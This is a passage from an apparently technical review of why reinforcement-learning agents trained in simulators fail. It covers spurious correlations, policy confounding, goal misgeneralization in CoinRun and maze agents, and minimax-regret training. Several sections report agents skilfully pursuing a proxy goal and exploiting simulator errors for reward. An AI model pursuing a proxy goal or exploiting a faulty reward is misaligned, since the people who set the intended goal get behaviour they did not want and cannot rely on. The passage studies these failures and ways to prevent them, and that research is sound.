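Fine-tuning could widen the difference between the two kinds of error. The same weights produce all of a network's predictions, so updates that improve its predictions of walking may worsen its predictions of stumbling. But copies fine-tuned on a mixture of walking and other motion also failed, so a lack of variety in the new data is probably not the full explanation.

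The failures may also have come from the penalty. When Li and colleagues' policy walks in the released simulator, the five heads disagree by 0.46 on average. In the simulators Singh trained from scratch on MuJoCo data, the average was between 1.08 and 2.04. Doubling the disagreement has the same effect as doubling λ, which in the invented example made standing still the best choice. Disagreement also rose in every fine-tuned copy except those with only five updates on walking data.

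If the penalty explains the failures, the policies failed because walking was penalized too heavily, not because they had found an error that increased their reward. However, 21 of the 27 failed policies fell in more than half of their episodes, so most of them were doing something other than standing still. Singh has not tested the explanation, but one could do so by rescaling the penalty in a failed copy, training new policies in it, and seeing whether they walk.

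### Running a trusted policy inside the simulator

Singh also tried a *walk test*, which takes a policy already known to walk, runs it inside the learned simulator, and compares the result with its behaviour in physics. The usual accuracy test replays recorded commands that stay the same whatever the network predicts, but in the walk test the policy responds to each prediction. If the network wrongly predicts that the robot is tilting, the policy tries to correct the tilt, and the network must then predict the effect of that correction. This *closed-loop* test is closer to the conditions of policy training.

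One simulator trained from scratch on the MuJoCo data shows the difference.

| | Released simulator | Trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error at 1 step | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Error at 8 steps | 0.149 | 0.124 |
| Error at 100 steps | 0.354 | 0.280 |
| Error at 368 steps | 0.718 | 1.616 |
| Imagined episodes in which the trusted policy falls | 0% | 39% |
| Tracking reward, as a share of that in physics | 87% | 47% |

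The new simulator was more accurate up to 100 steps, but the trusted policy often fell inside it.

The walk test gave the best ranking of the released simulator and its 18 fine-tuned copies. In this test, Singh measured how well the trusted policy followed its commands and how much the five heads disagreed while it walked. Each measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the walking scores of the newly trained policies, whereas prediction errors one and eight steps ahead ranked the simulators partly in reverse. This was a secondary result, and the simulators differed by only a few percentage points in how well the policy followed its commands.

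The test may mostly measure how far fine-tuning moved a copy from the released simulator, in which the trusted policy was trained. Simulators with a different origin would provide a better check. A team building its first learned simulator may also have no trusted policy to run. And because a trusted policy isn't being optimized in the simulator under test, it can run without triggering an error that a new policy would learn to exploit.

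## Simulated drivers and gridworld agents that rely on coincidences

The policies that fell in Singh's tests had trained in networks that predicted the wrong motion. A policy can also learn a spurious correlation in a simulator whose physics is exactly right. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) determine what follows an action in a given state, but not how often the robot reaches that state. If training never includes heavy traffic after dark, a simulated car can learn to treat darkness as a sign of an empty road, even if the simulator models its tyres and brakes perfectly.

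A simulator has *faulty physics* if it responds differently from the world to the same action in the same state. Even when the two respond alike, a robot can have *unrepresentative experience*, meaning that training covers a different mix of states from the one it meets later. The agent that followed grass and sand in Déletang and colleagues' maze had unrepresentative experience, since only the pairing of floor and pill changed between training and test. System identification can't prevent this kind of failure, because the simulator has no wrong parameter to correct.

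### A hidden common cause

Roads are usually busy by day and quiet at night. Traffic and brightness vary together because both follow the daily rhythm of sun and human activity, not because one causes the other. A car's sensors don't measure that rhythm. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Seeing is not Believing* to introduce the *confounder*, a hidden common cause that makes two quantities move together. A policy that has learned to expect empty roads in the dark may fail when a special event fills them at night. Robots that follow written instructions can pick up similar cues from the scene.

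Ding and colleagues describe such situations with a *state-confounded Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the usual formal model of states, actions, rewards and dynamics. Their version adds a hidden value c, drawn at each step from a distribution P_c. Each component i of the next state then follows its own rule,

s′ᵢ ~ Pᵢ(· | s, a, c).

The rules for brightness and traffic both depend on c, so brightness and traffic are correlated. The reward depends only on the state and the action. Changing P_c changes the dynamics averaged over c, but not the rules Pᵢ, which include the physics of the cars.

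Ordinary robust training prepares a policy for the worst dynamics within some distance σ of those in training:

max over π of min over P of J(π, P), with P within σ of P_train.

This has the same form as Pinto and colleagues' game against an adversary. Ding and colleagues keep the form but let only the distribution of the hidden cause vary:

max over π of min over P_c of J(π, P_c), with P_c within σ of its training distribution.

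Suppose brightness and traffic each range from 0 to 1. Training then produces states near (1, 1) by day and (0, 0) at night. A busy night is (0, 1), one unit away from both, so small disturbances around the training states never reach it. Disturbances large enough to reach it also produce many states that could never occur, and a policy trained to handle all of them becomes too cautious. Changing human activity without changing the sun produces the busy night directly.

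The proof that this can matter uses a small game. The state consists of two bits, both 0 at the start, and the agent earns 1 point for every step on which they match. On the first move the agent sets one bit and a hidden cause sets the other, and then both stay fixed. In training the hidden cause always sets its bit to 0, so the agent learns to choose 0 too. Ordinary robust training allows for some probability of ending up in the worst state whatever the agent does, so 0 remains the better choice. If the hidden cause may set its bit to 1 with a probability of up to 0.9, the safest policy is to choose between 0 and 1 by tossing a coin. Over 101 steps this policy earns 51 points on average, while always choosing 0 earns an average of 11 in the worst case.

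Ding and colleagues prove that, for large shifts in the hidden cause, there are problems with T steps in which their formulation gains at least T/8 over ordinary robust training, whatever σ the latter uses. The coin toss helps because the agent has to act before it sees the other bit. A driver can usually see the traffic, so a better driving policy would respond to the cars rather than the darkness.

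### Swapping one quantity at a time

Engineers rarely know the hidden cause, so the training algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates the effect of changing it. RSC-SAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method that learns from stored experience.

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the program stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. The program draws a batch of stored steps and selects a share β of them for alteration.
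3. In each selected state s it picks one component i at random and overwrites it with the value from another stored state k. It chooses the k that maximizes (sᵢ − kᵢ)² divided by the summed squared differences in all the other components.
4. A learned model predicts the reward and next state that would follow from the altered state.
5. SAC updates the policy on the mixture of original and altered steps.

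For example, a daytime state might have brightness 0.9, traffic 0.8 and speed 0.5. As a source for a new brightness value, a stored night state with values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 scores 0.64 / 0.36, or about 1.8, while another daytime state with values 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.01 / 0.01, or 1. The program therefore uses the night state's brightness, and the new state has values 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, which represent a busy road in the dark.

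The model in step 4 could undo this work if it learned the same coincidence and predicted that the traffic would vanish. To prevent that, it contains a *causal graph*, a table of ones and zeros that records which inputs may influence which outputs. Training penalizes every link, so the model tends to drop those it doesn't need for accurate predictions.

Nobody has to suspect brightness in advance, which removes part of the difficulty Jakobi had in finding the arbitrary parts of a simulator. But brightness must already be a separate number in the state. Ding and colleagues tested the algorithm on states of 12 to 110 numbers, not on camera images, where brightness affects every pixel. They acknowledge that a swap can break a real causal link along with a coincidental one.

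### Eight tasks with a coincidence built in

The researchers built four driving tasks in the simulator Carla and four robot-arm tasks in the simulator Robosuite. The table gives returns in the changed test, scaled so that ordinary SAC scores 1 in the training version of each task.

| Task | In training | In the changed test | SAC | Best of six other methods | RSC-SAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
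| Brightness | busy by day, empty in the evening | reversed | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Car type | trucks slow, motorcycles fast | reversed | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Crossing | pedestrians cross on green | they cross on red | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Behaviour | the other car speeds up | it slows down and blocks the road | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Lift | green cube on the left, red on the right | reversed | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
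| Wipe | direction of the dirt matches the side of a cube | reversed | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Stack | cube and plate on the same side | on opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Door | low handle on a near door, high on a far one | reversed | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC lost little performance in the training versions, scoring between 0.92 and 1.06. The other methods included two trained with random noise on the state and one trained against an adversary. Adding noise sometimes reduced performance. In the lifting task, the policy trained with Gaussian noise scored 0.31, well below ordinary SAC.

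Lifting is also the clearest intervention test of the eight. A cube's colour doesn't affect how to lift it, and the arm had practised on both sides of the table. When only the pairing changed, SAC lost 42% of its return, so its policy must have responded to colour. The results for stacking and doors are harder to interpret because both quantities matter to the task. A policy may fail on a near door with a high handle simply because it lacks practice with that combination, without any cue misleading it. In the behaviour task, another driver starts acting in a new way, so a drop in return doesn't show reliance on a coincidence either.

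Penalizing the weights on the policy's inputs encourages the network to ignore some of those inputs. This made SAC more robust when one of the paired quantities was irrelevant, but didn't help when both were relevant.

RSC-SAC worked well when it altered between 20% and 70% of the stored steps. At 1% it was no more robust than SAC, and above 80% it did badly even in the training version. The coincidences in these tasks were perfect or nearly perfect, whereas real roads are sometimes busy at night. Even a few busy nights in the training data would give an ordinary policy some chance to learn that darkness doesn't always mean light traffic.

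### A maze in which position replaces memory

A coincidence can also come from the agent's own behaviour. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this in a small gridworld, a simulated maze of square cells. The agent always observes its own position, but it observes a green or purple signal only at the start. It then travels to the right and has to enter the goal of the same colour. The reward is 1 for the correct goal and −1 for the wrong one, with a small penalty for each step. The agent can remember earlier observations, and it seems to need that ability here.

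Now suppose that after green the agent takes the upper row with probability p, and that after purple it takes the lower row with the same probability. If both signals are equally common, then

P(green | upper row) = p.

An agent that forgets the signal and heads for the goal that usually goes with its row picks the correct goal with probability p. Before step penalties, its average reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, while an agent that remembers the signal averages 1. Early in training, p is about 0.5, so the forgetful agent averages about 0. At p = 0.9, it averages 0.8. Once the agent always takes the same row after the same signal, both strategies average 1, and training no longer favours remembering the signal.

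The agent's own routine created this link between row and signal. Suau and colleagues call the effect *policy confounding*, because the policy itself acts as the common cause. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state on which the agent relies, here its position. The policy confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next state. The left side is the reward when the agent arrives in its usual way. The right side covers every state with that position, including those in which an experimenter has put the agent there. An agent that walks to the green goal by its usual route always earns 1, but one placed there might have seen either signal, so the reward could be 1 or −1.

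The researchers put ice in the middle of the maze to force the agent off its route. The ice made it slip from the upper row to the lower or vice versa. The agent could have walked to the same cells in the original maze. Suau and colleagues therefore call the failure *out-of-trajectory*, because it occurs in situations that the training environment allowed but the agent's settled policy no longer visited.

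They also give a hypothetical example of a robot that fetches coffee or makes copies. It normally reaches the coffee machine through a corridor and enters the printer room only to make copies. When the corridor is blocked one day, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with copies.

### Learning the signal and then forgetting it

The researchers compared PPO, which learns only from recent attempts by the current policy, with a deep Q-network (DQN), which also learns from a store of older ones. They used three gridworlds and ten training runs for each method. In the second gridworld, the agent must collect a key before opening a door, and in the test it starts near the door without the key. In the third, a diversion forces the agent into a row it normally never enters.

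PPO did well in all three training environments. In the changed tests, its return first rose, then fell once the agent had settled on a route. DQN kept performing well in both the training and changed versions, probably because its store of past steps still included attempts along other routes. When the researchers reduced the store from 100,000 steps to 10,000 in the icy maze, DQN's performance on ice fell too. Making the agent take a random action 10% of the time prevented this drop, even with the smaller store.

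An intervention test showed that the agent trained with PPO first learned to use its memory and then stopped. The researchers switched the remembered signal from green to purple, left every other observation unchanged, and measured how much the agent's action probabilities shifted. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect in the last cell before the goal, where the agent must choose. After 100,000 steps, it had no effect there and mattered only at the start.

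Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones maintained its performance on ice and helped with the diversion, but it didn't help with the key and the door. A later calculation for a similar corridor suggests why. An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time has the key on about 99.9% of its visits to the cell by the door, so it almost never finds itself there without the key.

### Giving less weight to the usual case

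That calculation comes from Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, which examines how the training algorithm weights such rare cases. Methods like PPO make an action more or less likely in proportion to a weight. One possible weight is Q(s, a), the average return that follows action a in state s. A more common one is the *advantage*,

A = Q(s, a) − V,

where V is the average return over all the states that look the same to the agent. Suau shows that

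A = (1 − p) · (Q − Q̃),

where p is the probability of this particular state and action, given what the agent takes into account, and Q̃ is the average Q of the alternatives. The more routine a case becomes, the smaller its weight.

The table shows the weights for moving right, towards the door, from the last cell before it. The agent uses only its position to choose a move.

| Chance of taking the best action | Visits with the key | With key: Q | With key: advantage | Without key: Q | Without key: advantage |
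| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

In the top row, p is 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 and Q̃ is about 0.478, so the advantage with the key is 0.584 × 0.522, or 0.305. With Q as the weight, every routine visit strengthens the tendency to move right by the same amount, and a mistaken move without the key has no effect. With the advantage as the weight, routine visits soon have almost no effect, while the rare mistake strongly weakens that tendency.

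The two weights lead to the same update when averaged over every possible attempt. In practice, their updates differ because each one uses a small batch, which may contain no visit without the key.

In all three gridworlds, PPO trained with the advantage did well in both the training and the changed versions, while PPO trained with Q did badly in the changed ones. The earlier PPO agents also used the advantage, but they had failed. Suau suspects that a common extra step was the cause. It rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which enlarges the small weights again. Restoring that step made PPO fail again in the corridor with the key.

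The reweighting may be only part of the explanation. In the icy maze, the agent trained with the advantage kept using several routes for each signal, so its position never became a reliable substitute for memory. Suau also draws no conclusions about more complex tasks. Muratore and colleagues trained their balancing machines with PPO, and Li and colleagues used it to train their walking robots, but no result here shows whether changing the weights would have made those policies more robust.

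### Walkers that take over from strangers

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) studied a harder task, controlling simulated walking robots. They trained 160 agents in MuJoCo, ten for each combination of four robots and four training methods. They then let one agent take over a robot in the middle of another agent's successful run. The physics stayed the same, and the original agent could almost always have carried on from that state. The table shows how often the robot fell when an agent continued from its own states and when it took over from another agent trained by the same method.

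| Simulated robot | PPO, own states | PPO, another agent's states | SAC, own states | SAC, another agent's states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Two-legged walker | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| One-legged hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Lan and colleagues saw that each humanoid agent held the upper body in its own fixed posture. An agent that takes over from another has to move the robot into its own posture without losing balance, which it has hardly practised. Training with disturbed observations wasn't enough to teach this, and humanoid agents trained that way still failed in 77.0% of takeovers from one another.

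Suau and colleagues regard these failures as a simple form of policy confounding, in which an agent memorizes which action goes with each familiar posture. The experiment clearly shows out-of-trajectory failure, but it doesn't identify a misleading feature, because nobody changed one part of the posture while holding the rest fixed, as Suau and colleagues did with the signal. A lack of practice would explain the falls equally well. Under either explanation, they are capability failures, since the robot falls over.

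The remedy was to start some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in its own training. The program keeps states that led to high reward over the next 50 steps. It draws five of them and starts from the one the agent's critic now rates lowest, a sign that the agent has become unfamiliar with it. For SAC humanoids taking over from other SAC agents, this reduced the rate of falls from 38.0% to 5.8%. The method needed no extra simulated steps and didn't reduce ordinary performance.

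Starting from other agents' states also worked, but only when the states came from enough agents. With states from one other agent, the failure rate rose to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that agent's way of moving. The rate fell to 11.4% with states from eight agents.

### A push or a slip on a real robot

All of these experiments took place in simulation, and those on policy confounding used only small gridworlds, but the risk they describe also applies to physical robots. If a person bumps into a robot or its foot slips, the robot can end up in a posture or place that its policy stopped visiting long before training ended. The simulator may have computed that state accurately, but the policy had little recent training in it. Bono and colleagues' wheeled robot may have had this problem when it stopped trying to use doorways after brief blockages, which were probably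 rare in its training. The simulated ant's low failure rates suggest that a stable four-legged body makes such states less dangerous.

Roboticists already widen a policy's experience by shoving simulated robots or varying the friction. These measures make the robot visit more postures and positions, but varying the friction doesn't break the correlation between darkness and empty roads. Wider experience also doesn't correct inaccurate physics. In Tan and colleagues' standard simulator, random shoves alone didn't make up for incorrectly modeled motors and delays.

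Engineers can look for out-of-trajectory failures before a robot leaves the simulator by placing the trained policy in states it no longer reaches by itself. States from another policy's successful runs are a good choice because those runs are evidence that a robot can recover from them.

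## When a trained agent keeps its skill and pursues the wrong goal

Déletang and colleagues' maze agent followed the floor instead of the pill. It kept its skill but often used it to reach the wrong place, which is an example of goal misgeneralization. By contrast, many of Lan and colleagues' simulated walkers fell when they took over from one another, which is a loss of skill.

A robot that has lost its skill can cause accidents, but a skilled robot with the wrong goal can do more harm because it can get into situations that an incompetent one would rarely reach.

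### Two definitions and a test

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) considers a policy that is trained on a reward R and then placed in a changed environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy then earns little reward under R because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′.

To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the policy takes. Either an *agent* with some goal produced the path, or a *device* did, meaning a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

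p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

The researchers tested the formula on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths to the goal's old position, the same as for paths to the true goal. It gave 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so someone has to judge a real robot by eye.

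In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the problem for any learning system and add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that it could learn the task there with little further training. The system's behaviour must also fit a goal other than the intended one, but the network need not represent that goal explicitly.

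The extra condition can make the two definitions classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose a delivery robot always found its shelf at the end of a corridor in training, and someone then moves the shelf to the top of a staircase that the robot can't climb. If the robot drives skilfully to the end of the corridor, this is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but not under Shah and colleagues', because the robot couldn't have reached the shelf.

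The condition can be hard to apply. In one medical example, a program for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues interpret this as the program pursuing the wrong goal, detecting rulers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) objects that this is a capability failure, because such a program can't competently recognize malignant lesions in more varied data. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer should depend on how much retraining the program would need.

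Both definitions lead to a two-part test of whether the robot is still competent in the new conditions and whether its behaviour fits a specific goal other than the intended one. Without a further restriction, any behaviour could pass the second part, because every behaviour is optimal for some reward. A robot stuck against a wall, for example, would score well under a reward for touching the wall. Shah and colleagues therefore require the policy to be close to optimal at some non-trivial task.

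One of their examples shows both outcomes in the same agent. In a simulated 3D world full of obstacles, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. Training rewarded only correct visits, but the agent often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which is a capability failure. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it still avoided the obstacles but followed the partner, and it scored far worse than a policy that acted at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting.

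### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past pits and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. The level ends when the character takes the coin, dies or runs out of time.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

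The researchers then trained more agents, randomizing the coin's position in a different share of levels for each. Randomizing it in 2% of levels, or about 2,000, was enough to make the agents miss the coin much less often, and larger shares helped further. In Shah and colleagues' replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere in the level.

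Success rates in this game need a baseline, because an agent that runs to the right hits many coins by accident. In the paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the standard training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that chose randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters.

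Shah and colleagues ran what amounts to an intervention test by making the coin invisible, and their agent's reward hardly changed. But Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than they calculated a policy that completely ignores it would, so the coin may have slightly influenced that agent.

Instead of learning to go right, the agent might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through it every time. But the critic, which estimates future return, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The policy had substituted going right for reaching the coin, while the critic had substituted reaching the wall.

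### Which wrong goal an agent learns

Other games produced similar results. The first three rows of the table come from Langosco and colleagues and the last from Shah and colleagues.

| Game | In training | In the changed test | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze with cheese | cheese always in the upper right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | the target is a yellow line | a red line and a yellow gem | usually went to the gem (89%) |
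| Keys and chests | two chests for every key, reward only for opening chests | two keys for every chest | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
| Apples and monsters | short episodes with monsters nearly always present | long episodes in which the monsters die out | kept collecting shields it no longer needed and ate fewer apples |

The amount of variation needed to prevent the failure differs between games. In the maze with cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

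Sometimes nobody can call an agent's choice wrong without knowing what the designer wanted. In the example of the line and the gem, nothing in training determined whether colour or shape should count. Langosco and colleagues' agent chose by colour, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually had more influence in their mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. The choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of the pairs, one per object, correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs.

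Brown and Young trained most of their agents in two stages, with a different target in each. After the second stage, the agents still had preferences from the first, even for features that the second target didn't have. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned much less about the second target's new features. Robots are often trained in stages too, first in simulation and then on real data. If they behave like these agents, a wrong goal learned in simulation could persist through later training on the robot, but this is a guess based on experiments in small mazes.

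### Lost skill, wrong goal or wrong reward

The table applies the test to failures from the earlier experiments and to one invented case. A failure counts as a wrong reward if the designer's reward formula would favour the behaviour even under correct physics.

| Failure | Still skilled? | What the behaviour fits | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A navigator that learned to slide gets stuck on a real wall | no | the intended goal, without success | lost skill |
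| ANYmal, trained with ideal motors, shakes and can't take a step | no | no goal | lost skill |
| The robot hand drops the block | no | the intended goal, without success | lost skill |
| The maze agent turns according to the floor | yes | going to the end that the floor used to indicate | wrong goal |
| A navigator drives to where targets stood in training (invented) | yes | reaching the old place | wrong goal |
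| A wheeled robot reverses near its target | yes | avoiding the penalty for turning round | wrong reward |

The sliding navigator still heads for the point it was given, but its method of getting past obstacles no longer works, whereas the hypothetical navigator gets past every obstacle and goes to the wrong place.

To identify a wrong goal, a tester has to move both the target and the robot's starting position. If only the target moves, a robot replaying a memorized route will end up at the old place, just as one pursuing the wrong goal would. A robot that still finds its way to the old place from new starting points is navigating there, while one that gets lost had memorized a route and fails for lack of skill.

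Some cases don't fit any of the three categories. For example, Bono and colleagues' robot gave up on doorways after brief blockages. It was competent and had the right goal, but it behaved as if it had a mistaken belief about doors.

The remedy depends on whether the robot lacks skill or is pursuing the wrong goal. More accurate simulated motors would help the robot that shakes, but the hypothetical navigator would still go to the wrong place, only more smoothly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about a policy that plans with two learned models, one predicting the effects of its actions and the other predicting reward. Improving the first model makes the policy more competent, but if the second is biased, the policy also becomes better at pursuing the wrong goal.

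### Two readings of simulator exploitation

Simulator exploitation is harder to classify. Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by whether the unintended behaviour scores highly on the reward function, as it does when the reward is misspecified, or poorly, as it does when the goal is misgeneralized. The robotic fish's fluttering tail earned a high return in the low-compute fluid model but would probably earn a low one in real water under the same formula, so its classification depends on where one computes the score.

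On one reading, the simulator is part of the specification. Training maximizes J_sim, which depends on the physics as much as on the reward formula, so a designer who supplies the wrong physics has specified the wrong objective. The remedy is then to correct the physics or to forbid the unwanted behaviour, as Maloney and colleagues did when they limited the tail's frequency.

On the other reading, the reward correctly specified the goal, which was for the fish to reach its target, but the policy learned a proxy that matched this goal only in the simulator. This reading suggests keeping the reward and adding training situations in which the proxy fails.

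Shah and colleagues' distinction between incorrect and incomplete feedback helps to identify which remedy can work. In CoinRun, running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward in training. The feedback is correct but incomplete, and adding a few levels with the coin moved is enough to distinguish the two goals. When an agent exploits a simulator error, the exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour, so the feedback is incorrect. Adding variety can then help only if some of the training simulators lack the error. Otherwise, someone has to fix the physics.

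A project can have both problems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and that the system may then also generalize badly from it. Even if we blame an exploit on a proxy, it is goal misgeneralization only if the robot stays competent. A fish that flutters its tail and barely moves doesn't qualify, because it has lost its skill.

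### Why average return neglects rare situations

If a few well-chosen situations can determine whether an agent learns the goal or the proxy, training should be designed to find them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this without knowing the proxy in advance.

A *level* is one complete environment, such as a maze with its walls and cheese in place. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than C. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

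Ordinary training maximizes the average return over the training levels. No real training run finds the exact maximum, so suppose that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training may therefore stop at such a policy, which can lose more than βC on average after deployment. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, because it doesn't consider which policies a network tends to learn.

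The alternative uses *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level θ:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the average return in that level. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

min over π of max over θ of G(π, θ).

An invented example shows the difference. A mouse looks for cheese that is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels.

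| Policy | Regret, cheese in the corner | Regret, cheese elsewhere | Average regret in training | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the corner | 0 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Go to the cheese, a little slowly | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Training for average performance favors a mouse that goes to the corner unless the cheese is elsewhere in more than about 3.3% of levels. Training for minimax regret favors a mouse that seeks the cheese however rare those levels are, because the worst case doesn't depend on how often it occurs.

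A policy that can observe the whole level could in principle act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum is guaranteed a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels after deployment. If the policy can't observe everything, this bound rises by the smallest worst-case regret that any single policy can achieve. Robots are usually in this position, since a camera doesn't show how slippery a table is.

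An adversary that seeks low return, like the one in Pinto and colleagues' game, would be less useful here. It can choose mazes where walls block off the cheese, so every policy scores zero and there is nothing to learn. Regret in such a maze is also zero, so an adversary that seeks high regret does not choose it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained policies with an adversary that seeks low return, the policies did not perform capably in any of the levels.

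### Minimax regret in practice

No program can search all levels for the worst one, so the researchers used two approximate methods, PLR and ACCEL, which store difficult levels.

1. The program generates new levels from the ordinary training distribution, runs the current policy in them and estimates its regret.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates, up to 4,096 of them.
3. It trains the policy with PPO on levels from the store and updates their estimates.
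4. ACCEL also makes small random changes to these levels, such as adding a wall, and stores the results if they show high regret.

The program estimates regret by subtracting the policy's current average return from the highest return that any attempt has achieved in the level. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the best possible return exactly, which they could do because the mazes were small.

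The experiments tested the methods on a mouse in three grid mazes. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third is a version of the game with keys and chests. The share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

Domain randomization, which trains for average return across levels, needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in the corner maze and the game with keys, but 1% was enough in the dish maze. Below these thresholds, the policies still did well in ordinary levels and skilfully pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones, meeting both criteria for goal misgeneralization. Every regret method learned the right goal in the corner maze with 1%. ACCEL with exact regret did so in all three mazes at every share above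 zero, even 0.001%. Training with the regret methods took up to twice as long.

The remaining failures come from the approximations. PLR can only store a distinguishing level after the generator happens to produce one. Some trained policies also failed to find the cheese in particular positions. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with *estimated* regret did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in that game's distinguishing levels, so attempts rarely achieved a high return by chance. The best recorded return was therefore too low, and the program underestimated the regret of the levels that training required. SPOTA also underestimates regret when its reference policies are poor. Nobody can calculate the best possible return for a walking robot, so engineers would have to rely on estimates.

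The theory also assumes that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, and simulator exploitation violates this assumption. If an exploit earns the highest return in a faulty simulator, a policy that behaves as intended has regret there, and training would push it towards the exploit.

The regret methods also failed when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, unless ACCEL's random changes could create some, for instance by moving the cheese. Armstrong and colleagues address the case in which such levels appear only after training and come without rewards. Their agent explored 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins. A proprietary algorithm then proposed two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin, and a person could pick the correct one from a pair of images. After further training on that reward, the agent got the coin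 in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. The paper's subtitle calls this solving goal misgeneralization, which overstates the result because the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

### Little evidence from real robots

All of these agents operated in games or simulated worlds, and clear demonstrations of goal misgeneralization on a physical robot are hard to find. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* judged the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralization weak overall and found no case in which it had caused real-world harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

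Reported cases may be scarce partly because this failure is rare in robots. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can misgeneralize its goal only if its training was varied enough to make its skills robust. Many of the robots described so far lost their skill as soon as they left the simulator, and when a robot falls over, observers can't tell which goal it would have pursued.

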